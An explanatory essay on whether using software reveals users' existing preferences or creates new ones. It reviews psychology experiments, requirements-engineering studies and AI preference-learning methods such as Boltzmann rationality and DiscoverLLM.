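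The artifact can't easily explain this result. In Brehm's experiment, a person's choice is evidence of what they already liked. Here the person had originally chosen the other face, so any existing preference should have made her more likely to choose it again. Instead, her second choice shifted towards the face she had rejected. For faces, at least, people who falsely believe they chose an option can come to prefer it, even though their original choice suggested they preferred the other one.

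The experiment has limits. People rarely have strong feelings about faces that are close in attractiveness, and the choice between them has no consequences. The final ratings came in the same session as the trick, so they don't show whether the preference would last until the next day. Some people may also have been too polite to point out an experimenter's apparent mistake, so the number of exchanges they reported may understate how many they noticed.

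One can also describe this as learning. The participant was given evidence that she had picked this face and reasonably concluded that she liked it. Izuma and Murayama mention a rival to dissonance theory, self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do. If the evidence had been true, she would have been discovering a preference, but it was false, so she ended up with one that matched nothing she had felt before. Neither she nor someone who read only her final ratings could have told the difference. Something similar could happen to the manager if the analyst records in the minutes of their meeting that she asked for the chart.

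### Preferences that shift before the decision

Festinger held that people reduce dissonance only after they commit to a choice. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak argue in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* that preferences change before then. Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined that they were about to graduate and rated how desirable they would find job features such as a 40-minute commute or a private office. They also rated how important commute, office, salary and holidays were. After an unrelated task, they received two job offers. A store chain called Splendor offered a short commute and a private office, but a salary $600 below the industry average and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered $800 above the average and more holiday, but a long commute and a cubicle.

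To tip the decision, the researchers placed one employer's office in a fun part of town and the other's in a dull industrial area, and varied which was which. About four in five students chose the job with the better location. The students then rated the features again. Those who had chosen Splendor rated private offices and short commutes more favorably than before, and those who had chosen Bonnie's Best rated them less favorably. Before the offers arrived, the two groups had not differed reliably in how important they considered the office or the commute, but afterwards they did.

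Chen and Risen's objection applies here to some extent, because the researchers sorted students by the job they chose. But location drove most of the choices, so the choices revealed much less about what the students already thought of commuting. This makes the experiment a good example of constructed weights, since whether there are decent restaurants near an office should have no bearing on how bad it is to work in a cubicle.

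In a second experiment with another 80 students, the researchers removed the difference in location and told the students to hold off deciding because a corporation might buy one of the companies. While they waited, the students rated the features again, and only then said which company they were leaning towards. The ratings of students who later picked Bonnie's Best had already shifted in its favour, and they shifted little more after the decision. The early shift was smaller and not reliable among those who picked Splendor. Overall, the evidence suggests that people adjust what they care about while they are deciding, and that this helps them decide.

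Lee and Holyoak (2024) link the spreading of alternatives to people refining their estimates of what each option is worth, whereas the usual explanation is dissonance reduction. Some of this refinement would be discovery. A person choosing between two jobs thinks harder about commuting than she did when filling in a form, and may realize that she had underrated how much she hates traffic. But discovery alone would not explain why a random fact about restaurants pushed people towards opposite views of commuting. So the students were probably both discovering preferences and forming new ones, and the experiment can't show in what proportion.

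### How long the change lasts

If a manager talks herself into the long report during a meeting, her preference for it may fade soon after she signs off. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues repeated the job experiment with 28 students and brought them back a week later. The students learned that neither offer was still open because both companies had moved out of state, and they rated the same features again. Their ratings can be combined into a score from −5 to +5 for how strongly they favoured the chosen job. The score was 0.41 before the offers, 0.95 at the decision and 0.10 a week later, which is not significantly different from the starting score.

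The importance ratings returned less closely to their starting values. At first, students gave an average importance of 5.7 out of 8 both to the features on which the job they later chose was strong and to those on which it was weak. When they decided, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, a gap of 1.33 points. A week later they were 5.16 and 4.75, a gap of only 0.41, but students still rated the chosen job's weak points as less important than they had initially.

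In another experiment, 82 students chose between two pairs of jobs and rated the features again within about 15 minutes. By then, the ratings of three of the four groups of choosers were back near their starting point, but those of the fourth group, who had picked Bonnie's Best, had not returned at all. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, though they wonder whether accepting a long commute and a cubicle for a higher salary made these students unusually self-conscious about the decision. They also note that, on average, students slightly preferred the job they later chose from the start, and that the decision increased that preference and never reversed it.

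Even a temporary shift in preference can do lasting damage, because people make their decisions while it is strongest. Simon and colleagues suggest that this is why clothes that looked wonderful in the shop hang unworn in the closet. Similarly, a user may approve a prototype at the end of a demonstration, then tell the analyst a week later that she wants something else. She may simply have returned to the weaker preference she had before the demonstration, without having learned anything or changed her tastes since.

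This may not apply to the manager. Simon and colleagues say their results concern decisions that people stop thinking about once they make them, like most of the choices involved in remodelling a house. They expect shifts to last longer when the options are new to people or when people keep returning to a decision, as a driver does when he regrets his car each time he fills the tank. The manager opens her report every morning and had never had one like it before. Another difference is that the students were choosing between imaginary jobs.

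Older studies disagree about how long the spread lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on smell preferences, reviews two of them. In one, on books, the spread appeared immediately after the choice and stayed about the same at 3, 10 and 30 minutes. In the other, on jobs, there was no spread at first and a reversal after 4 minutes, which the researcher attributed to regret. There was a spread after 15 minutes but none after 90 minutes.

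Both used Brehm's original design, and the artifact makes long-lasting spreads hard to interpret. In the example of the list and the chart, the manager's second ratings were 5.5 and 4.5 because she had always liked them that much, and she would give the same ratings a year later. Finding a spread months afterwards is therefore no sign that the choice caused it, since an existing preference can last that long too. A spread that disappears is better evidence that the choice changed something, though only for a while.

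Sharot and other colleagues tried to avoid this problem by following people for three years and adding a control condition in which the choices were made only at the end. Izuma and Murayama have two doubts about the result. First, people may choose more or less erratically after three years, so the control may not match. Second, although the two conditions differed on the first day, the researchers did not report a significant difference between them three years later, which was the comparison that mattered.

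Preferences seem to last longer after practice than after a single choice. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested which kinds of experience make preferences stable. They had 84 students choose between unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the points awarded for them. In the first round, some students only read descriptions of the noises, while others also heard them. Some made easy choices, in which one option was plainly better, and others made hard ones. Everyone made 45 more choices between pairs of noises, then rated all ten noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often students' choices contradicted their ratings.

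The totals did not differ significantly between the conditions Hoeffler and Ariely compared. Three of the groups grew more consistent over time, but the students who had begun with hard choices showed no clear trend, which the researchers take to mean that these students' preferences had stabilized earlier. The results for confidence were clearer, with students who had begun with easy choices surer of their preferences throughout than those who had begun with hard ones, though no more consistent. Apparently they took the ease of the opening round as a sign that they knew what they liked. A user who confidently approves one of two mock-ups when the other is obviously poor may be making the same mistake.

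In another of their studies, 39 students made twelve choices among microwave ovens, three at a time, and became faster and more consistent. Their choices contradicted their later ratings 60 percent of the time in the first half and 49 percent in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about 67 percent of the time, ignoring ties, so the students' preferences became more stable but were still unstable at the end.

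Hoeffler and Ariely separate this settling down, which they call consolidation, from acquiring a taste. In consolidation, a person starts out vague about how much weight to give an attribute and becomes precise. In acquiring a taste, the weight itself changes, as when people start on sweet, light beer and end up preferring bitter beer they once would have disliked. Hoeffler and Ariely studied only consolidation. They measured how consistently students applied their weights, but not whether students who started differently came to like different noises. People could consolidate around whatever weights their early experience happened to suggest, which would make their final preferences stable but path dependent.

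There is some reason to expect that using software can change what people prefer. Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray reported in 2003 that when an online tool recommended products based on certain attributes, those attributes also affected what people bought later. The effect may have been partly learning, if shoppers took the tool's questions as a hint about what experts consider important, but even then the tool's builders influenced what shoppers later wanted.

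### An experiment that could tell revealing from creating

Together these studies suggest how an experiment on the clinic report would have to work. Researchers could recruit 400 managers and toss a coin for each to decide which report they use first, the long one or the short one. Each manager would spend a week with that report and then a week with the other. As the same-information test requires, the researchers would tell everyone about the coin toss and give everyone the same timings of how long each report takes to read. After the two weeks, they would ask the managers which report they prefer, then take both reports away for a month and ask again.

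The researchers would compare managers by which report a coin flip gave them first, not by which report they chose. This spreads existing tastes evenly across the two groups and so avoids the artifact in Brehm's design. Waiting a month would distinguish a lasting change from the kind of shift that Simon and colleagues saw fade. Because asking may itself form a preference, the researchers would ask only half of each group the first question and see whether the others answer differently a month later.

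The table gives invented results for three possibilities, as the share of managers who prefer the short report.

| | Straight after: long first | Straight after: short first | A month later: long first | A month later: short first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use reveals a preference | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Use creates a temporary one | 50% | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| Use creates a lasting one | 50% | 85% | 50% | 85% |

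To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, the size that Enisman and colleagues estimate, the experiment would need about 100 people in each of the two groups being compared. It has two orders and two schedules of questions. The studies pooled for that estimate had about 51 participants on average.

Even from a clean result, we would learn more about managers in general than about any one of them. If 50 percent of one group and 85 percent of the other permanently prefer the short report, then the order in which they used the reports determined the preference of at least 35 percent of managers, and possibly as many as 65 percent. If 70 percent of both groups prefer it, the order may have affected nobody, or some managers may have grown attached to whichever report they used first while just as many grew tired of it.

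## What software users ask for once they have seen a system

Software teams, which rarely run anything like the experiment with 400 managers, get requests from one user at a time and have to decide what kind each one is. Mike Cohn, who writes and teaches about agile development (building software in short cycles and showing users each partial version), sorts requirements into three kinds, which Mountain Goat Software's *Agile Requirements Gathering* explains with a trip to the grocery store. *Known* requirements are what users state when asked, like the items on a shopping list. *Overlooked* requirements are what those conversations miss, like the orange juice a shopper forgot to write down. *Emergent* requirements surface only as the team builds the product. Cohn's example is the Sumo, a huge pimpled orange he had never heard of until a store employee gave him a sample, after which he put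 four in his cart.

The orange juice is a latent preference, because the shopper already wanted it and any reminder would have worked. Cohn's preference for the Sumo probably wasn't constructed, though it looks that way, because he presumably already liked fruit of that sort and the sample only taught him that this one tasted good. He would probably also have wanted some if he had first tried it at a friend's house, so his preference passes the same-information test. The emergent kind therefore includes both users who learn a fact and users who form a preference. Cohn defines it as what an interviewer could not have found out, which covers both, so he doesn't need to distinguish them any more than Boehm does.

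Known requirements may not express old preferences either. The clinic manager's twelve fields were a known requirement, but she may have started wanting them while the analyst was questioning her. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (Ralph and Oates, 2018) mentions a project to introduce a virtual learning environment, the software a school uses to run its courses. Some users asked to run two at once, although having several was the main problem with the existing setup.

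Cohn's pie chart shows half of requirements as known, a quarter as overlooked and a quarter as emergent, but he gives no data for these proportions.

### One customer, thirty analysts

Debnath, Spoletini and Ferrari, in *From Ideas to Expressed Needs*, measured how much written requirements differ from a customer's first ideas. They recruited 58 students to act as analysts for a summer camp that wanted a management system. Debnath played the camp's administrator and prepared by studying about 50 user stories, which are one-sentence requests such as a parent's wish to see whether she has made all her payments. The students never saw these stories. Each student interviewed him for 15 minutes, worked on the results for two weeks using notes, diagrams or mock-ups, interviewed him for another 15 minutes, and then wrote 50 to 60 user stories.

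Two of the researchers compared the work of 30 students with the original list. On average, 34 percent of a student's stories contained only what the original list already had. Another 58 percent added something new within one of its categories, and 17 percent belonged to a new category. (The figures add up to more than 100, presumably because a story could get more than one label.) The emphasis also changed:

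| Category of user story | Share of the original list | Average share of a student's list |
|---|---|---|
| Registering campers and managing their profiles | 64% | 26% |
| Communication | 15% | 32% |
| Staff | 9% | 15% |
| Running individual camps | 8% | 10% |
| Facilities | 6% | 8% |

More than 65 percent of the students asked for social media features, which weren't on the original list, and more than 35 percent added a way to pay through the system. Only about a quarter mentioned consent forms, which were on the list.

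This does not prove that interviews create requirements, because the customer was a researcher playing a part and his "initial ideas" came from a published dataset. He answered freely only where the list gave him no reasonable answer. When a student asked about social media, he had no real preference to reveal or form. Some stories did not come from him at all. One student wrote that a government employee should be able to see the safety records of the camp's equipment, which nobody had discussed. Debnath and colleagues think a real administrator would probably have known about this but not thought to mention it. If so, the student guessed a latent preference without checking it.

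Thirty analysts started from the same customer and the same brief, a strength most software studies lack, and they described noticeably different systems. The written requirements were therefore path dependent, but the customer's preferences may not have been, because 50 or 60 stories can cover only part of what a person wants and two analysts could each uncover a different part. To find out, the researchers would have had to show a real customer several of the finished lists and ask which system he preferred. They would also have needed more than one customer, since this one had probably heard many of the questions before by the last interview.

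### Liking a description and liking the thing

Some users may change their minds after a demonstration only because they learn what a description meant. Proynova and Paech's *Do Stakeholders Understand Feature Descriptions?* examined this with 56 people at a requirements engineering conference in 2012. The participants read descriptions of 15 features of a program for managing receipts, and rated how clearly they could picture each one and how much they expected to like it. They then watched recordings of one of the researchers using a prototype, and rated how well each feature matched what they had pictured and how much they liked it now.

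The more clearly a participant could picture a feature, the more she expected to like it (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Clarity was also related to how well the real feature matched her picture (0.37), but it was almost unrelated to how much she liked the feature after seeing it (0.08). People seem to give higher ratings to features they can easily picture from a description, and this advantage seems to disappear once they see the feature on screen. A team that ranks features by such ratings would partly be ranking how clearly it had described them.

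Proynova and Paech mainly wanted to know how well people's expected liking of a feature predicts their later liking, but they don't report that correlation. They report a correlation of −0.23 between how clearly people pictured a feature and how much their liking of it changed, and they interpret this as a sign that people who understand a feature predict their own reaction better. But their printed formula subtracts the earlier rating from the later one. If they calculated the change that way, the correlation shows only that liking tended to fall more, or rise less, for features people had pictured more clearly.

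The experiment can't show whether the recordings revealed preferences or created them, because all participants read descriptions of the features and then watched the same recordings. The recordings could have corrected a wrong impression, and the way the researcher used the program could also have won people over or put them off. Proynova and Paech did, however, describe the features to some participants as separate user stories and to others as tasks with proposed solutions. The change in liking did not differ significantly between the two groups. Equivalent descriptions therefore seem to have produced equivalent answers, though with only 56 participants the test could have missed a moderate difference.

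The participants' written comments are more suggestive. Many wanted to export reports to common formats such as Word or PDF, and many wanted the program to read receipts so reliably that they would never have to correct it. They made these requests after reading about the new program and watching it work, but people probably don't need to see receipt software to know that they dislike correcting a machine's mistakes.

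In *User-Involved Preference Elicitation*, Pu, Faltings and Torrens describe search tools they built around this kind of reaction. They observe that a traveller doesn't think to say where he would like to change planes until a program proposes an airport he dislikes. Their flight-search tool asked only for a destination and a range of dates, then found 30 possible trips, showed one in detail and let the user click on whatever he objected to. Most users could state only their most basic preferences in advance but found it easier to criticize an example, especially one that went against their wishes.

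Saying that an example violates a preference assumes that the preference already existed. This is probably right for the airport, since someone who has spent a miserable night in a particular terminal will object to it whichever trip the program shows him first. The assumption is weaker when the traveller is weighing a longer stopover against a lower fare, which he may never have done before. Pu and colleagues speak of "hidden" preferences but also cite research on how people construct them, so they don't commit to either view. They tested their tools informally during development and give no numbers. Their findings help a designer decide when to ask people what they want, but they are weak evidence about whether those preferences already existed.

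### Whether there are requirements to find

Some researchers doubt that software projects have many requirements at all, early or late. Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, defines a requirement strictly, as a feature that a system must have to achieve a goal. A feature is then required only if every design that would achieve the goal has it. If *n* designs would work, and their sets of features are F₁ to Fₙ, the requirements are the features they all share:

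R = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

Suppose the clinic manager wants to know by nine o'clock who missed an appointment the day before. The four-field report would achieve this, and so would a screen on her office wall. Both display a list of names, so the list looks like a requirement. But the receptionist could phone her instead, so the list is only a feature of the two designs already considered. In Ralph's own example, a company is writing a detailed specification for antivirus software when someone asks why it doesn't just switch to Mac OS or Linux.

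Ralph concludes that the designs that would work may have nothing in common, in which case there are no requirements. Even if all the known designs share a feature, he adds, another design might work without it. He says he has seen at least three projects that produced no meaningful requirement, only goals, design decisions and wish-list items labelled as requirements. He worries that the label stops teams from looking for better designs.

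This argument is about what a project needs, and Ralph explicitly leaves wants and preferences out of his definition. The manager could strongly prefer the short report to a phone call even though her goal requires neither. Ralph and Oates come closer to saying that designers and users invent the requests together. They argue that most so-called requirements are design decisions, and that designers try out solutions to understand a problem, adjusting the goals as they go. They draw on research into how designers work, a field in which Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross gave a well-known 2001 account of how problem and solution develop together, or co-evolve. On this view, an analyst who shows the manager a draft is helping to decide what the problem is.

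One reply is that users' requests change while their goals stay the same. Pu and colleagues describe a traveller near Geneva who has to be in Frankfurt by three in the afternoon. If a booking site asks for his departure time first, he has to guess, and may say nine in the morning. He then never sees the non-stop flight at noon, which would also get him there in time. If he later asks for that flight, he is still pursuing the same goal. They draw on the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who separates fundamental objectives from the means of achieving them. Someone who insists on a minivan may just want room for luggage, which a station wagon would also provide. If most late requests are like this, users mainly learn better ways to get what they wanted from the start.

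Ralph could accept all of this, since he takes the goal as given and allows that an analyst can often state it. Ralph and Oates could not, because they say that goals in real projects are often unknown, ambiguous or in dispute. They are probably right about organizations, but for one person the answer depends on how broadly the analyst describes the goal. The manager would still want a smooth morning after almost any change in her requests, but almost any report would be compatible with that wish, so knowing it would not help the analyst much. If he describes her goals more precisely, as speed and completeness, she could still form her trade-off between them during use. The argument from stable goals is therefore most convincing when a single goal decides the matter, as with the flight to Frankfurt.

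*A Never-Ending Story* (2025) takes a middle position. It describes the belief that good engineering yields a complete set of requirements as one of the field's misunderstandings, but it also says people "can and must" engineer requirements, and it describes the work as a kind of education. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't settle whether later requirements reveal existing preferences or create new ones, because a good teacher both corrects pupils' mistakes and changes what they care about.

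### Judging what a model has made

Language models have made it easy to watch people's standards change, because a model can quickly give a person dozens of outputs to judge. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues described how people need criteria to grade these outputs but also work out their criteria by grading, a pattern the researchers called criteria drift. They added that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

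Their study was small and qualitative, and the drift could reflect either existing preferences or new ones. Someone grading summaries might add a rule against exclamation marks after reading a summary full of them. She may have always hated exclamation marks but never expected to see any in a summary, or she may have had no view until that one annoyed her. Researchers could separate these cases by giving similar graders the same outputs in different orders and comparing their final criteria.

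More recent studies look at tools that generate whole interfaces. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) first showed ten people the same pre-generated interfaces and asked what they would change, which produced 332 requests. For an event planner with a pie chart of the budget, one participant wanted to click into the slices for more detail, another wanted a plain list because "what to buy matters, not percentages", and a third had no use for the chart. Since all three saw the same chart, the differences must have come from the people. This favours the latent reading a little, although people with different habits could also form different preferences on the spot.

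In the main study, 12 people used a program that builds an interface on request and adds marks to it, such as a question, an empty slot or a set of alternatives. Over 36 sessions, the program showed 330 marks and participants acted on 139. Of the 169 preferences they rated, participants attributed 63 percent to "seeing the mark" and the rest to something "already on your mind". Kim and colleagues conclude that many of the preferences had not existed before.

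The question they asked can't support that conclusion. The shopper wasn't thinking about orange juice either until he walked past it. People often aren't thinking about their latent preferences, so the 63 percent could include preferences they already had, preferences based on a new fact, and preferences they formed on the spot. At the marks, 79 percent of people's choices were for an alternative the program had offered. This seems to be better evidence of the program's influence, but people might pick from a menu because it contains what they want, because picking is easier than typing, or because the menu has changed what they want. One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it". This person may not have known that the alternatives existed.

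Kim and colleagues also found little sign that people made the same choices from one session to the next, but they could compare only six pairs of choices. They acknowledge that they had no comparison group using an interface without marks.

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *DuetUI*, asked 12 people to design interfaces for planning a trip and for moving to a new city, using a chatbot and a program that turns descriptions into working mock-ups. All 12 began with a basic aim, got a first result and then refined it. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that people's intent emerges through interaction, but two of the participants they quote seem to mean different things. One wanted a first version in order to "see how far it is from the final requirement", as though the requirement already existed. Another said, "after I see something, I might have different ideas". Both built something,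 looked at it and asked for changes, so a researcher who recorded only their actions could not tell the two cases apart.

Researchers sometimes assume that users' ideas develop along with the design. Hegemann, Wen and colleagues (2026) do so openly in *ToMigo*, their paper on building a graphic design tool. But their preparatory survey shows how much people can convey before they see any design. They asked 100 people to imagine hiring a designer for a birthday invitation, upload three images as inspiration and explain what the designer should take from each. Some wrote only a word, such as "colors", while others wrote whole paragraphs. Looking for the images could have shaped their ideas, but they clearly had some preferences before seeing a draft.

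Pyae (2026), in *From Prompts to Worlds*, studied 24 people using Marble, a commercial program that turns a written description into a three-dimensional place they can explore. Pyae concludes that users develop their intent by interacting with the program, but one finding seems to fit better with the view that their preferences already existed. Participants could easily describe a theme or an atmosphere but had trouble specifying layout and scale, which Pyae attributes to the limits of language rather than to a lack of skill. They may have had a layout in mind that they couldn't put into words, though some may have had none. Participants also found it hard to refine their worlds because each attempt was slow and the program gave unclear feedback, so the version at which a user stopped is poor evidence of what she wanted, either at the start or by the end.

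### Giving people different first versions

These researchers all observed each user with only one first version, so they could not see what she would have asked for after a different one. None of them randomly gave similar people different first versions and then offered everyone the same final choice. The closest experiment is probably Häubl and Murray's, in which the attributes a shopping tool used for its recommendations later affected what people bought. But they studied shoppers choosing products, not users asking for changes to a system.

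The experiment with 400 managers would now be easy to run on software. A program that generates interfaces could give a random half of its users a list and the other half a board with columns. A week later, it could show everyone both layouts and ask which they want to keep.

The experiment would also test whether users can reliably report where their preferences came from. The researchers could ask everyone, as Kim and colleagues did, whether their preference was already on their mind. If the answers are reliable, people who say it was should be less affected by which layout they saw first than people who say it came from seeing the layout. If both groups are affected equally, the answers are unreliable, and we can learn very little from the figure of 63 percent.

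Generative tools already come close to this experiment by accident. As Pyae notes, their output can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so two people who type the same request may get different first versions by chance. A company with good logs could compare what these people ask for next, but it would still have to offer them the same options later. Some first versions will also be worse than others, and a user who starts with a bad one may ask for less because she has learned not to expect much from the program.

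## How an AI agent should act if intent exists but is unstated

An AI agent that works for one person can't run a large study to learn where her requests come from, so it has to start from an assumption. The usual one is that she already has a preference and the agent has yet to find it. In the mathematical version, the principal (the person the agent acts for) has a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome and is fixed before the agent arrives. The agent can't see this function, so it has to infer it from what she does and says, then act to make the number as high as possible.

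Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this model to rational choice theory, in which people's choices reveal what they prefer. Two common methods rely on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the model treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. An agent built to treat preferences as static assumes the latent view of the clinic manager's request.

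### Choices as noisy evidence

People sometimes pick the option they like less, so the model has to allow for mistakes. The most common way of doing this is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely but never certain. The probability that the principal picks option *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β × U(*c*)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all the options

where U(*c*) is the utility she expects from *c*, and β is a rationality parameter. If β is 0, she picks at random. As β grows, she picks the best option almost every time.

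Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the manager equally likely: the short report is worth 2 more to her than the long one, or the long one is worth 2 more than the short. With β at 1, she picks the short report with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, if she wants the short one, and with probability 0.12 if she wants the long one. When she picks the short report, the agent's probability that she wants it rises from 0.5 to 0.88. When she picks it again, the probability becomes

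0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98

The figures depend only on the product of β and the difference in utility. A manager who cares half as much but chooses twice as reliably would produce the same figures, so the agent can't tell from them whether a manager has a strong preference or chooses carefully.

Now suppose that people keep whichever version they see first nine times out of ten, whatever they wanted beforehand, and that the agent showed the manager the short report first. Both hypotheses then predict that she will keep it with probability 0.9. The update is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the result is the same after a hundred such choices. An agent that applied the Boltzmann formula would reach 0.98 after she kept the short report twice. If it had shown her the long report first, it would probably have become just as sure that she wanted the long one.

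Changing the order of the options can sometimes reveal that a choice came from how the agent presented them and not from an existing preference. A manager who takes whatever is at the top of the screen will switch to the long report when the agent moves it there. But a manager who came to prefer the short report during her first week with it will keep choosing it wherever it appears, so the agent cannot tell her apart from someone who had always wanted it.

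The fixed function also cannot represent a change of mind. If she picks the short report twice and then the long report twice, the four choices cancel out and the agent is back at 0.5. It treats her choices as erratic, although she may have been quite sure both before and after the switch.

### Which options to show

If the preference already exists, the agent should show her options that its competing hypotheses about that preference rank differently. In the two-attribute example, the agent might be unsure whether a point of ease counts 2 or 6 to her. After her week of use, she will choose the short report over the original long one with either value, so offering her that choice again would waste her time.

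The long report with the better layout is a more useful offer because it is worth 1 more to her than the short one if ease has a weight of 2, and 7 less if ease has a weight of 6. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, she accepts it 73 percent of the time at the lower weight and less than 0.1 percent of the time at the higher one. If she accepts, the agent can be more than 99 percent sure of the lower weight. If she declines, it should put 79 percent probability on the higher one. Declining is weaker evidence because the two reports are close in value at the lower weight, so she would still turn down the long one about a quarter of the time.

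The agent should stop asking questions once no answer would change what it does, and it needn't ask at all when any reasonable choice would suit the user. It also doesn't have to learn everything by watching her. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a person can say in one sentence that she wants coffee at eight every morning, whereas demonstrating it would mean making the coffee herself for several days.

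Under this model, when the manager asks the agent to drop the room numbers, the agent should conclude that she never wanted them and that its earlier reports were worse than it had thought. It should also think it less likely that she wants similar fields, and consider removing them from a weekly report she hasn't complained about. Apart from the time a bad draft wastes, it needn't worry about which draft she sees first, because under this model no draft can change what she wants. This assumption is very convenient for a designer, but harmful if drafts do influence the people who use them.

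### Training a model to draw out hidden requirements

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed recent attempt to build such an agent, designed for open-ended work such as writing and drawing. It starts from the premise that clarifying questions fail when users can't answer them. Someone who asks for an essay with "a unique tone" may not be able to say which tone when the assistant asks, but can call one draft too emotional and the next too distant.

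They train language models on simulated users, because nobody can look inside a real user's head to check whether the assistant has found what she wants. Another language model plays each user and works from a tree of requirements that the researchers prepare in advance. A tree might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet", and from there to both "includes a cat" and "indoor setting". At the start, the simulated user knows only a few general requirements near the top. Each reply from the assistant can add to them:

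known requirements after the reply = known requirements before it + every available requirement that the reply engages

A requirement is available if the user already knows its parent in the tree. A reply engages a requirement by asking about it directly or by showing something that satisfies it. If the assistant writes a poem about a dog, the user realizes that she wants a pet, and "cat" becomes available. She still can't ask for a cat, only say something like "maybe another type of pet?", and asking her the open question "what type of pet?" doesn't help the assistant. A near miss, such as a dog where the tree specifies a cat, adds 0.25 to a running score. When the score passes a threshold that the program draws at random between 0 and 1, the requirement moves up one stage, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered.

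The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered requirement and loses up to one point for length. In most of the training, the penalty is 0.001 for each token (a word or piece of a word) beyond 250, so a reply of 750 tokens that brings out two requirements earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. At each turn of the practice conversations, two assistants replied, and the reply with the higher reward won. Kim, Lee and colleagues then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to imitate the winning replies, to prefer them to the losing ones, or both. They also trained one version of Qwen directly on the reward.

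The discovery score below is the percentage of hidden requirements the model uncovered within five turns, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. The comparison models are the untrained model, the same model with instructions to help users explore, and, for Llama, a rival called CollabLLM that was trained to ask clarifying questions.

| Best discovery score | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
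|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparison versions | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, comparison versions | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

The gains are real but modest, and slightly overstated because each row takes the best of several versions for each task. They held up when the researchers used a different language model to play the user. But even the trained models' final pieces met fewer than 40 percent of the most specific requirements that counted towards the score. CollabLLM found fewer requirements than the untrained Llama on all three tasks, which Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute to its asking questions that the users couldn't answer. That result is partly due to the test's own rule that users can't answer such questions. The simulator built for CollabLLM is a fairer test, because its user has a complete article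 in mind from the start, and DiscoverLLM did better there too.

Next, 75 people recruited online wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. In the DiscoverLLM group, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model and 72 percent for the one with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people, so DiscoverLLM led the untrained model by one person. DiscoverLLM users also rated their finished writing higher, tended to spend less time, and were more satisfied early in the conversation. Some said that it "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming.

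### What a simulated user can show

Kim, Lee and colleagues openly state the assumption behind this approach, writing that "we model discovery rather than construction". In their model, the assistant can only bring out possibilities that users are already disposed towards. They add that real users may start with no direction and construct their intent entirely through the interaction, which would give the assistant more influence over it. Their abstract is less careful, since it describes models that help users "form and discover their intents".

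When researchers simulate a user with a prewritten tree of requirements, they know the right answer, so they can test two assistants on the same hidden requirements and count how many each finds. Studies of real users can't measure this as directly. Simulation can show that offering concrete options works better than asking open questions, if people can recognize what they want but can't say it.

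The simulation can't show that real people's preferences exist before they voice them, because the researchers wrote down everything the simulated user would ask for in advance. None of those requests could be evidence of a constructed preference. A simulated user who wants a cat in the poem can't come to want a dog, however charming the assistant's dog is. If two assistants bring out different requirements, they have only found different parts of the same tree, so their users can't end up with incompatible wishes.

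The way the trees were made may also misrepresent how people form intentions. A language model listed the characteristics of a finished story, article or drawing, then made them progressively vaguer to produce the upper branches. The simulated user has therefore wanted the finished story from the start. But the person who wrote the original may have decided on the cat halfway through writing, as the research on writing and design that the paper cites would suggest. By the same reasoning, the clinic manager would always have wanted four fields because she ended up with four.

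The study of real users tested a related assumption, that people keep the requirements they have discovered. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal, such as a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". This suggests that the simulation isn't wildly unrealistic about how conversations go. But it is weak evidence about where the requirements came from, because the task took only about 15 minutes on average, and the students who priced unpleasant noises also stayed consistent with an arbitrary starting point for at least about that long.

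### Reflection before the agent learns

DiscoverLLM gets users to react to drafts. An agent can also get the principal to think about her reasons before it learns a reward function from her answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this using GPT-3.5. In the first study, 21 students watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid where other agents had their own orchards, and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

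The system first groups the recorded scenes by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. She says whether the behaviour is respectful and why. The language model then suggests features she may be relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and others she might consider. If her view changes as a result, she goes through the scenes again. Next, she judges the scene with the most uncertain prediction, since her answer there should be the most informative. Uncertainty is one minus the difference between the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful", so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whereas 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. The whole conversation then serves as her personal reward function, which the language model applies to new scenes.

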